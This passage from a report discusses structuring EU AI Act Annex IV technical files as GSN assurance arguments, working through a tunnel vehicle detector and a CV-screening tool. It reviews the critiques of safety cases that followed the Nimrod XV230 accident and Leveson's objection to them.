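According to Locherer and colleagues, two standards now require developers to compile an assurance argument: ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a skeleton argument for an AI system, which developers can adapt.

Both also use safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the argument still holds. Locherer and colleagues contrast these with ordinary performance measures such as a detection rate. For a system that detects people, an indicator might count how many frames in a row it misses the same person. More than five misses in a row would put the claim in doubt, and the developer would have to investigate the cause. For the tunnel, the operator could count the stopped vehicles that road patrols find before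 the detector does.

Neither document is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, but both show that vehicle safety experts considered a list of documents insufficient for learned components. Locherer and colleagues reach the same conclusion for machinery, and say that a good assurance argument would help a notified body judge an AI safety component without retesting the whole system.

### Can anyone divide up learned behaviour?

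Locherer and colleagues want an assessor to be able to examine each claim and its evidence in isolation, as the subgoals of a GSN diagram allow. A sceptic can object that learned behaviour does not divide into separate claims, so the diagram's structure is misleading.

The objection applies most strongly to dividing the network into parts. An engineer can support a claim about a braking system with claims about its pump, valves and software, because each part has its own function. A neural network has no separate layer for motorcycles or for night. The provider could train two separate networks, but the same problem would arise inside each one.

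Dividing the claim by conditions is more promising but has a similar weakness. The detector may work well at night, in spray and on motorcycles when the provider tests each condition separately, yet fail to find a motorcycle in spray at night. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, not counting other conditions such as dirty lenses or faded paint.

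One option is to make the claim about the system as a whole. The figure of 380 out of 400 describes the complete detector and can be measured without knowing how the network works inside. The supporting claims can be about the evidence: that the footage represents the tunnel, that the labels are correct and that the developers never saw the test data. An assessor can examine each of these separately. However, the provider can claim no more than the tests support, which can be very little, as Littlewood and Strigini showed.

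A second safeguard can make up some of the difference. Suppose the provider adds a radar sensor that misses 10% of stopped vehicles. Of every 1,000 vehicles that stop, the cameras miss about 50. If the radar's misses were independent of the cameras', the two together would miss about 5, but if the radar missed half of the vehicles that the cameras missed, they would miss 25. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such overlap is common even when separate teams write two programs for the same job, because a case on which one program fails is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. Radar and cameras should share fewer misses than two camera networks would, because darkness does not affect radar, though a motorcycle is a small target for both. The provider would have to measure the overlap and revisit the detector's classification as high-risk, which assumed that no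 other system would catch a missed vehicle.

The provider can also limit where and when the system relies on the network. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that returns control to the driver when the light falls below a set level. In the tunnel, a smoke sensor could switch the signals to red whenever smoke made the cameras unreliable, and the provider would no longer need to claim that the network works in smoke. Such limits remove whole groups of combinations from the argument, but they work only for conditions that somebody anticipated and a sensor can measure. They wouldn't help with an unusual vehicle in good light.

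These replies answer most of the objection in the tunnel case. A provider should not claim that examining the network's parts has shown it to be safe, and should treat good results in each separate condition as weak evidence about combinations of conditions. But the provider can still build an argument about the whole system, its evidence and its safeguards. If the safety target is so high that neither tests nor safeguards can support it, the argument will have an obvious gap, and the provider should not use the network for that job.

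### Systems built on general-purpose models

A provider could also build the detector by sending video frames to a general-purpose model, trained on a broad mix of text and images, and asking it whether a vehicle has stopped. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that this makes a safety case harder to write because developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour varies with the wording of the request. The model's supplier may also update it without telling the provider, and the result of 380 out of 400 would then describe a model that the detector no longer uses.

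Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, along with patterns for handling capabilities that appear only during evaluation, the lack of a known right answer, frequent updates and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Their case study is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Experts can disagree about which bid is best, so a developer may have to argue that the system is no worse than the existing process. That argument is reasonable only if the existing process is acceptable, and often nobody has formally assessed it. The tunnel's provider has less need of such comparisons because, apart from a few borderline cases, it is clear whether a vehicle has stopped.

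*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises many published safety cases for the most capable AI models for depending too heavily on tests shortly before release. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not merely because they did not crash in tests. A developer should therefore also present evidence about, for example, how it chose training data and managed risks. The paper also points to a published argument that uses test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without any reasoning to connect the two.

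Tests alone can support only limited claims, so evidence about development is useful, but it is limited too. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone who knows nothing else about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successful projects, the ninth still has a one in ten chance of failing, and few companies have built eight comparable safety systems on general-purpose models.

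## An Annex IV file written as an argument

To write the tunnel detector's Annex IV file as an argument, the provider starts from the legal requirements and works down to the test reports. The top goal might read:

> Version 3 of the detector meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when the operator uses it under tunnel operating conditions issue 2.

Context boxes beside the goal refer to the system description, the intended purpose and the operating conditions, which include traffic at all hours. The strategy splits the argument into one goal for each of Articles 9 to 15.

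| Article | Goal for the detector | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider has identified the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the remaining risk is acceptable | Hazard analysis, with reasons for accepting each remaining risk |
| 10, data | The footage for training and testing is representative of this tunnel | Records of when and where the provider filmed, and how people labelled the result |
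| 11, documentation | The file is up to date and contains everything in Annex IV | Completed checklist |
| 12, record-keeping | The detector automatically logs enough to reconstruct a missed vehicle or a false alarm | Logs from staged stops |
| 13, information for deployers | Control-room staff can interpret an alarm and know when not to rely on the detector | Trial with staff who have only the instructions for use |
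| 14, human oversight | Staff can recognise a mistaken lane closure and reverse it | Timed exercises in the control room |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The detector reaches an appropriate level of all three and maintains it in use | Developed in full below |

The step from these seven goals to the top goal is unusually secure, because the law defines compliance as meeting these requirements. (Article 8, the only other article in Section 2, mostly covers how providers apply the rest.) When the Act was a proposal, Adler and Kläs (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, suggested that a regulation could fix the first reasoning steps of an assurance case and turn the resulting high-level claims into legal requirements. They also noticed an unstated argument behind the Act, that its measures are effective and don't waste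 effort better spent on other ways of reducing risk. The tunnel's provider doesn't have to defend that argument, so the top goal is about compliance rather than safety. A safety case in the British sense would fit under the Article 9 goal.

The Article 11 goal is about the file itself, and a checklist is enough to support it. The Article 13 goal is harder to define. *Translating EU AI Act Transparency Requirements into Software Engineering Specifications* (Almentero, Sousa and colleagues, 2026) derives nine requirements from that article for an illustrative credit-scoring system, most with a measurable threshold. For example, the guide to interpreting the system's output must score at least 60 out of 100 for reading ease. The paper presents the thresholds as illustrations and treats transparency as a matter of degree.

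A GSN goal must be true or false, so the tunnel's provider would need two goals here, one that the guide scores at least 60 for reading ease and another that a guide with that score is clear enough for the control room. The second goal is the important one, because reading-ease formulas count words and syllables and would give a good score to a wrong instruction if it was short and simple. Almentero and colleagues also conclude that parts of Article 13 cannot become a technical specification, because their meaning depends on where people use the system and how courts interpret the text.

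### The accuracy and robustness branch

Articles 9 to 15 give few concrete instructions. Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describe the requirements as high-level and leave it to the provider to demonstrate that a system meets them. For the detector, the Article 15 goal might divide like this:

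- Goal A: Finding 98% of stopped vehicles, with at most two false lane closures a month, is an appropriate level of accuracy for this tunnel.
- Goal B: The detector finds at least 98% of the vehicles that stop.
  - Goal B1: It does so in daytime. Solution: detection test report, issue 2.
  - Goal B2: It does so at night. (Undeveloped.)
- Goal C: The detector causes at most two false lane closures a month. Solution: log of a six-month trial in which it ran without controlling the signals.
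- Goal D: The system closes the lane within five seconds of finding a stopped vehicle. Solution: lane-closure timing report, section 2.
- Goal E: If a camera fails, a lens gets dirty or smoke fills the tunnel, the system still meets goals B to D or switches to a safe fallback. Solution: fault trial report.
- Goal F: The control room would notice any foreseeable attempt to disable or mislead the detector. Solution: report by outside security testers.
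- Goal G: The detector will continue to perform at this level. Solution: monitoring plan.

An earlier version of the detector found 380 of 400 stopped vehicles and missed the 98% target. Suppose the provider has since retrained it and tested it on 2,000 new recorded stops, all filmed between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. It found 1,978 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 98.3% to 99.3% for the detection rate. Goal B1 is now well supported if the footage is typical of daytime traffic.

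As Locherer and colleagues point out, Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider must choose the 98% target before seeing the result. This is hard to reconcile with SCSC's advice to weaken a goal until the evidence supports it. A provider who lowers the target to 92% after a failed test has fitted the threshold to the data. It can still propose a lower target, but it should explain why that target suits the tunnel and then test against it with new footage.

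Goal A is the easiest to overlook, because no test report can establish it. If about 50 vehicles a year stop in the lanes, a detector that finds 98% of them will miss about one a year, and the provider has to explain why that is acceptable. Because Article 9 requires risk reduction as far as technically feasible and does not mention cost, an assessor could object that the detector has no radar sensor. The provider would then have to add one or show that it would not work, perhaps because reflections from the tunnel walls cause too many false alarms.

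Goal E is about robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that machine learning research uses the word for methods that limit unwanted changes in a model's output once it is in real use. The goal as written covers only three disturbances, and a reviewer should ask where the list came from. The provider can cite the hazard analysis as context if the list came from there, but needs a better list if an engineer simply thought of three things that might go wrong.

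### From daylight footage to a claim about the night

Nothing in an inventory file prompts anyone to compare the hours of filming with the tunnel's opening hours. In the argument, goal B inherits the top goal's operating conditions, which include night. The daytime report covers only part of goal B, so the provider needs goal B2. The hollow diamond under B2 shows that this goal has no evidence yet.

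To develop goal B2, the provider could have staff park vehicles in the closed tunnel at night. 150 independent trials without a miss would be enough to support 98% with 95% confidence. It could instead defend the daytime footage with lighting measurements and a separate test with headlights. This is cheaper but leaves more room for doubt, since something else might change after dark, such as the mix of lorries and cars. The provider could also withdraw the claim, restrict the detector to daytime and have staff watch the cameras at night. The intended purpose and the instructions for use would then have to change, and the operator might reasonably decide it no longer wants the product.

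The UK Ministry of Defence recommends drawing the diagram early in a project and using it to plan what evidence to collect. Some claims will rest on assumptions at first, and testing should gradually replace these with evidence. A provider might write "headlights do not reduce the detection rate" as an assumption in the first month and schedule the night trials to check it. If the provider waited until a week before the product went on sale to draw the diagram, it would find this gap too late to fill it.

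The notation doesn't force anyone to split goal B. A careless author could attach the daytime report directly to "the detector finds at least 98% of the vehicles that stop" without breaking the notation's rules. But the reviewer would still have the claim, its operating conditions and the report on one page, and would only need to open the report and check what time of day the provider filmed. With an inventory file, the reviewer would first have to work out which claim to check.

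### What each part of Annex IV becomes

Most of the annex's contents fit naturally into an argument. The table uses the annex's wording from the Future of Life Institute's published copy.

| Annex IV point | Role in the argument | For the tunnel detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) to (g): purpose, version, hardware, software, interface | Context | Fixes which version, cameras and tunnel the goals are about |
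| 1(h): instructions for use | Context, and evidence for Article 13 | Tells staff when not to rely on the detector |
| 2(a): development steps, third-party models | Context, and evidence about development | Names the pre-trained network that the provider adapted |
| 2(b): design choices, with "rationale and assumptions", and trade-offs | Justifications, assumptions and claims | Explains the balance between misses and false alarms |
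| 2(c): architecture and computing resources | Context | Shows how an alarm reaches the signals |
| 2(d): training data, labelling and cleaning | Evidence for Article 10 | Gives the hours and weather in the footage |
| 2(e): assessment of human oversight | Claim, with its reasons | Staff can reverse a mistaken closure |
| 2(f): planned changes and how the system will stay compliant | Context and a claim | Retraining twice a year will not lower the detection rate |
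| 2(g): test procedures, metrics, logs and signed reports | Evidence | 1,978 of 2,000 stops |
| 2(h): cybersecurity measures | Context until somebody tests them, then evidence | Access controls on the camera network |
| 3: capabilities, limitations, foreseeable risks | Claims about performance, context, and a source of defeaters | The detector is unreliable in smoke |
| 4: appropriateness of the metrics | Claim | Detection within seconds matters more than accuracy on single images |
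| 5: risk management system | Evidence for Article 9, and the hazards to argue over | List of hazards |
| 6: changes during the system's life | Plain record | Shows which test reports predate the current version |
| 7: harmonised standards, or the solutions adopted instead | A reason to accept a claim where a standard applies; otherwise strategies and claims | How the provider meets Article 15 without a standard |
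| 8: EU declaration of conformity | Plain document | Signed copy |
| 9: monitoring after release | Evidence for a claim about the future | Monitoring plan |

The annex already requires reasons under points 2(b), 2(e), 4 and 7. Most of these reasons belong in goals rather than in justification ovals, because a statement such as "our metric is appropriate" can be false. Ovals are better for explaining harmless choices, such as dividing the argument by time of day instead of by vehicle type.

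The declaration of conformity must stay outside the argument. It makes the same claim as the top goal, so citing it as evidence would be circular. The change record and the photographs that point 1(f) requires can also remain ordinary documents that goals can cite as context where necessary.

The provider also has to add the claims for which the annex has no heading, such as goal A.

### Proposals from researchers

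Several researchers have connected the Act to structured arguments, but few have tried such an argument on a real product. Matsuno applied the notation to the law itself in *A GSN-based requirement analysis of the EU AI regulation*, a paper from the safety-engineering conference SAFECOMP that Lee and colleagues cite.

The Fraunhofer group begins by translating the law into engineering terms. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Jessica Kelly (not Tim Kelly, who developed GSN), Zafar and colleagues (2024) extended an international quality standard for AI systems with attributes it lacked, such as human oversight, then matched Articles 9 to 15 to the expanded set of attributes. Article 15 corresponds to attributes including functional correctness, robustness and fault tolerance. The researchers made the matches from their own experience, so another team might match them differently.

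They then write a contract for each company in the supply chain. The company guarantees a property of its part, provided certain assumptions hold, and each assumption becomes a technical requirement for another company in the chain. The tunnel detector's provider might guarantee a detection rate if the images are sharp, and the camera manufacturer would then have to guarantee that they are. Heidemann and colleagues turn such contracts into GSN diagrams, with the guarantees as goals, for three illustrative products: a self-parking car, an inspection robot that must stop when a person approaches, and a brain-computer interface.

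Giving each assumption its own line makes it easy for a reader to challenge. In the brain-computer example, the developer guarantees good explanations of how a program classifies medical images, on the assumption that the program is accurate enough "on training data". Accuracy on the training data is poor evidence of accuracy on new patients, because the program may have overfitted.

Locherer and colleagues propose an "efficient assurance argument", meaning one that an assessor with limited time can evaluate. It has four characteristics:

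- The developers build the argument as they build the system, using tools and methods that are already well understood.
- Each claim is precise enough to measure.
- An assessor can understand and check the model and the assumptions about its task and surroundings.
- The chain from claims to evidence is rigorous.

They find that the Act's rules on documentation, risk management and quality management overlap heavily with what such an argument needs. They also give a good reason for assessors to look beyond standard tests. A product-safety test might require a sensor to detect a black cylinder, and a developer could train a network to recognise exactly that cylinder. One remedy they suggest is for the certification authority to create its own representative test data, which developers would not see in advance.

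The proposal is conceptual and covers only functional safety. Locherer and colleagues wrote it for industrial machinery subject to both the Act and the Machinery Regulation, but since the 2026 amendment the makers of such machinery no longer prepare an Annex IV file under the Act. The four characteristics would suit the tunnel detector just as well. Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that small companies might struggle, because qualified tools and processes are expensive to set up and pay off only over many products.

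*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) is closer to a checklist. It divides the Act's obligations into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and attaches 66 verification activities to them. Each activity is either a control, which examines a process or document, or a test of how the system behaves. The paper labels 13 of the 66 as tests. For robustness, it lists activities such as stress testing, deliberately causing faults, attacking the system as an adversary would, and checking that a human can take over.

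This is the only proposal that its designers applied to a real product under development, a system for detecting cyberattacks on vehicles at the Swedish lorry maker Scania. Some entries describe completed work, such as tests with synthetic attacks. Others are still instructions, such as to provide the detection rate or to map each requirement of the Act to its evidence. The exercise shows that engineers can fit a real project into the scheme, but it doesn't yet show that the completed scheme would satisfy an assessor.

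The tunnel's provider could use the mapping to check whether its argument leaves out any kind of evidence. But the mapping links an obligation to an activity without giving the reasoning that connects them. Under accuracy and uncertainty, for example, the only activity is to review whether the model's confidence scores match its performance. A detector that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time would pass this review, even though it is wrong too often to control a motorway.

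### A tool that screens CVs

A tool that ranks job applicants is a harder test of the form. Annex III lists the filtering of job applications, and Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The tool's provider therefore has to support a goal such as "the remaining risk of discrimination is acceptable", which may not make sense as a goal.

The safety case method arguably extends to fundamental rights. The Act treats rights as something a provider can put at risk and protect, and point 2(g) of Annex IV requires metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a GSN template for ethical claims, and *E-LENS* (2025) also uses assurance cases for ethical requirements.

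Discrimination can also be a physical risk. In the inspection-robot example by Heidemann and colleagues, the robot has to detect people from every demographic group equally well, because a worker it detects less reliably is in more danger. The researchers' argument depends on the assumptions that the training data represent the workforce and that each group's data cover the full range of conditions, such as lighting. The developer also guarantees that it will use the demographic labels only to measure and correct bias.

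A provider could also argue that a risk is "acceptable" because it did everything one could reasonably expect to prevent unfair rejections, rather than because the number of victims is tolerable. This argument would take the approach of *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, which interprets the Act using two ideas from the theory of risk regulation, reasonableness and residual risk.

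Another option is to compare the tool with the people it replaces. Lee and colleagues did this for their system that evaluates bids for government contracts, in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. They claim that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial with 200 synthetic bids, pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of reviews and human-AI pairs in 2.8%, and the team had set a limit of 5%. These figures support a claim about consistency but are weak evidence of fairness, because two reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree.

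The comparison has a deeper problem in recruitment, because an employer can't defend unequal treatment by pointing out that it used to be worse. Suppose that, among equally qualified applicants, human recruiters shortlisted 20% of the men and 15% of the women, while the tool shortlists 20% and 16%. The tool is an improvement, but it still favours men. For the tunnel, a similar improvement over the old system would be a fairly good argument for installing the detector.

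People who reject the goal altogether can build on this. Road users all share the small risk of a missed vehicle, and nobody knows in advance who will be hit, so an average rate describes the danger sensibly. But an applicant whom the tool marks down because she is a woman has been wronged individually, and treating 99% of women fairly does not excuse that. The harm is also hard to detect, because the operator soon learns of a missed vehicle, whereas a rejected applicant usually never learns why she was rejected. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) questions whether a risk-based approach can protect fundamental rights, and points out that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis. Without one, a provider has little guidance on what could outweigh a risk to somebody's rights.

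Even the choice of measure is a judgement about fairness. Imagine 100 male applicants, 50 of them qualified, and 100 female applicants, 40 of them qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 men and 40 women, so its error rates would be equal but its selection rates would differ. To equalise the selection rates at 50%, it would have to shortlist 10 unqualified women. And "qualified" may reflect the opinions of recruiters who underrated women. Under point 4 of Annex IV, the provider has to explain why its metric is appropriate, and testing cannot settle that question here.

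EU equality law suggests a way to divide the claim. Treating someone worse because of their sex or ethnic origin is almost never lawful, however rarely it happens. A neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The provider could therefore replace the single goal about acceptable risk with these:

- Changing only the name and other signs of an applicant's sex does not change the ranking. (Evidence: tests on pairs of otherwise identical CVs.)
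- Among equally qualified applicants, the shortlisting rates for men and women differ by no more than a stated amount. (Evidence: test results, with a defence of how the provider measured qualification.)
- Any remaining difference comes from criteria that are necessary for the job. (Support: an analysis of the job and written legal reasons.)

Engineers can support the first two goals much as they would support a detection rate. The third is a legal conclusion, which a court could reject even if all the test results are excellent. So the form can handle rights claims if the provider keeps the facts separate from the legal judgement. A provider who writes "the risk of discrimination is below 1%" is using a number that no law sets, and the diagram may make it look more authoritative than it is.

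### Three ways to arrange the file

A provider who wants to use an argument still has to decide how to combine it with the list in Annex IV.

In a file written purely as an argument, the goals determine the order, and each document appears wherever it supports a goal. The reasoning is easy to follow. However, an official who wants only the labelling procedure has to work out which branch contains it, and two providers may divide their arguments so differently that nobody can compare them. The provider also has to find a place for photographs and change records that support no particular claim. Software may reduce the work of maintaining a large argument. *SmartGSN* (2024), for example, describes an online tool that uses generative AI to manage assurance cases. Somebody who understands the system still has to check the software's output.

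A pure inventory has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It may be enough for a simple system whose provider can rely on harmonised standards for most requirements.

The third design is an inventory with an argument as its index. The provider keeps the nine points in their legal order, perhaps using RAD-AI's sections for the technical parts, and numbers each document. A short argument at the front sets out the goals and cites the numbered documents as its evidence. Each document lists the goals it supports. The entry for the daytime test might read "2(g), document 14, supports goal B1".

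The cross-references reveal goals that lack evidence, such as B2, because these have no document number. They also reveal test reports that no goal cites. Such a report is either unnecessary or, more worryingly, contains a result that the provider preferred not to discuss. GSN suits this design well because a GSN solution is only a reference, so the evidence can stay in its Annex IV section.

The main danger is that the argument and its supporting documents do not match. Engineers may replace a document with a new report and forget to update the argument. The provider can reduce this risk by checking the affected goals before approving any new document. The provider may also hire a consultant to write the argument last, as an introduction to a file that nobody planned around it. This is harder to prevent, and a reader might not notice it.

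The index also takes extra work, but a small provider can limit that work by developing an argument only where judgement is involved. For the tunnel detector, that means mostly Articles 9, 10, 14 and 15, while checklists would be enough for most of Articles 11 and 12. I would choose this design for the detector because Annex IV requires the documents anyway and the additional argument might fill ten pages. If a harmonised standard on accuracy appears, some of those pages could be reduced to a claim, with evidence, that the provider followed it.

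## Whether structured arguments lead to better judgements

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Anyone who recommends a structured argument for an Annex IV file has to explain why this safety case did not help prevent the accident.

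### How the Nimrod safety case failed

Charles Haddon-Cave, the senior barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in the lower fuselage. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created this danger. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that the overflow valve and the pipe were probably both working as designed.

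The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team later classed it as "tolerable".

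Three organisations could have noticed that the Nimrod safety case was incomplete. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. People assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

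The Military Aviation Authority lists several factual errors in the document:

| Claim in the safety case | Reality |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the affected area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
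| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988 |

A mechanic or a member of the crew could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

The accident isn't clear evidence for either form of documentation. A one-question checklist, "is every hazard closed?", would have stopped the handover if anybody had used it honestly. An argument would have needed evidence for the claim about fire suppression, and anybody looking for it would have found that there was no such system. Neither would have worked with reviewers who didn't read the file. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, so he blamed how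 people had produced this one rather than the idea of a safety case.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave therefore recommended keeping safety cases but changing how the ministry produced them. Each aircraft type would have one concise case and one risk register. The armed forces and their regulator would write the case instead of paying industry to do it, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He wanted to rename the safety case a "risk case", because its purpose was to manage risk, not assume safety. He would define it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

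In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave also warned about GSN. The top goal is the claim that the system is safe, so an author can easily start from that conclusion and work backwards. He had seen diagrams yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

Others had made many of his criticisms before. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had complained that operators relied on consultants to write their safety cases. One former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

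The ministry considered the "risk case" and rejected it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It did create the Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry's procurement body, Defence Equipment & Support, counts among the review's most significant results. The new regulator kept the definition from Defence Standard 00-56, but found that many safety cases were only stores of evidence, with "no coherent thread" connecting the evidence to the overall claim. In 2016, researchers it had commissioned recommended that its regulations require argument-based safety cases, and it accepted the recommendation. The regulator's decision to respond to an unsuccessful safety case by asking for a better argument is informed support for argument-based safety cases, but it doesn't show that aircraft have become safer as a result.

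### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Her objection has roughly four premises:

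1. The authors of a safety case know from the start which conclusion they have to reach.
2. People in that position tend to look for supporting evidence and to overlook or discount the rest. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
3. Authors often write the case after the design is finished, when they have a strong reason to defend what already exists.
4. There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

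If these claims are true, a safety case could do harm even if producing it took no time or money, because it would make people more confident without making the system safer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes the extreme form of this as a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe.

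The tunnel detector's provider faces the same danger, because it starts with the goal that version 3 meets the Act's requirements and can't sell the product unless it reaches that conclusion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says this statement is why her paper attracted so much attention in the American debate that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The statement is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation, and Britain imposed safety cases on the industry in response to a terrible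 accident. A fairer comparison would look at similar platforms under different rules, or at the same platforms before and after the rules changed. But the weakness of Leveson's comparison does not show that safety cases work, and evidence that they do is still missing.

### Replies to Leveson

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the suggestion that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth the cost. This reply puts structured arguments and Annex IV's list of headings on an equal footing, since nobody has shown that the headings prevent accidents either. It is less helpful to a provider with a limited budget, because the list is compulsory and a structured argument is an extra, so its supporters have to show that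 it adds something.

Confirmation bias comes from the provider's interests as well as from the form of the document. A provider filling in a template still wants to sell its product, and can choose flattering metrics and leave out a bad test. In an argument, it at least has to attach its chosen result to a claim that a reader can dispute, although fluent reasoning can also disguise thin evidence. One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, suggests that "bias" is a useful word only where the argument misrepresents the world, and mentions a considerable worry that most safety cases misrepresent it.

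A similar dispute has begun over safety cases for the most capable AI models. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because writing a safety case harms their thinking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if developers work this way, and the paper's criticism of last-minute testing suggests that many do not.

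### What anyone has measured

There is good evidence that real safety cases contain errors. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues classified the fallacies that occur in safety arguments, drawing partly on a survey of real arguments. A typical fallacy is to treat the absence of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The tunnel's provider would commit it by arguing that the detector must be safe because nobody crashed during a six-month trial.

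Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has also reviewed many safety cases. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the HSE found that poor ones contained assertions instead of reasoning, relied on unstated assumptions and missed major hazards. They also dealt badly with software and with data of uncertain origin, both of which matter for a learned component. Studies like these show how arguments go wrong, but not how often an inventory would have gone wrong in the same situation.

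Tim Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?* describes seven traps. In one that is particularly relevant to an Annex IV file, authors can become so occupied with going through a standard clause by clause that they lose sight of whether the system is safe. The tunnel argument makes this mistake more likely because it has a goal for each of Articles 9 to 15. Another trap is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and only refer the reader to the hazard log, when the real position is more complicated. Kelly also warned that a complicated, colourful diagram gives its author and readers too much confidence.

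Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reported to NASA in 2017 on what it means for assurance cases to "work". They collected the claimed benefits of the method, and the evidence for and against them, from published work and interviews with practitioners. Their report is useful for identifying what to test, but practitioners who believe that a method helped them can't know what would have happened without it.

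Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation people use influences the structure of their safety arguments. The experiment covers how people write arguments, but a regulator also needs to know whether structured notation helps readers find more faults in them.

No published experiment appears to have given assessors the same evidence as either an argument or a checklist and compared their decisions. The premise that assessors judge a file better when it contains an argument is therefore plausible but untested.

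Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could write the tunnel file once as an inventory and once as an argument, leaving the same flaw in both: all the footage was filmed in daytime. They would give each assessor one version and the same amount of time, then count how many in each group noticed the flaw. If 40% would notice it in the inventory and 60% in the argument, the researchers would need about 95 assessors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need some files without flaws, because assessors who reject everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

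### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers propose calculating how confident a reader should be in an argument's conclusion by assigning a number to each piece of evidence and combining the numbers up to the top goal. Graydon and Holloway examined these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer, instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible answers.

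Two deliberately simple rules show how this can happen. Suppose the tunnel argument has ten goals, one for each hazard, and the provider is 99% confident in nine of them and 10% confident in the goal about smoke. Taking the average gives

(9 × 0.99 + 0.10) ÷ 10 = 0.901

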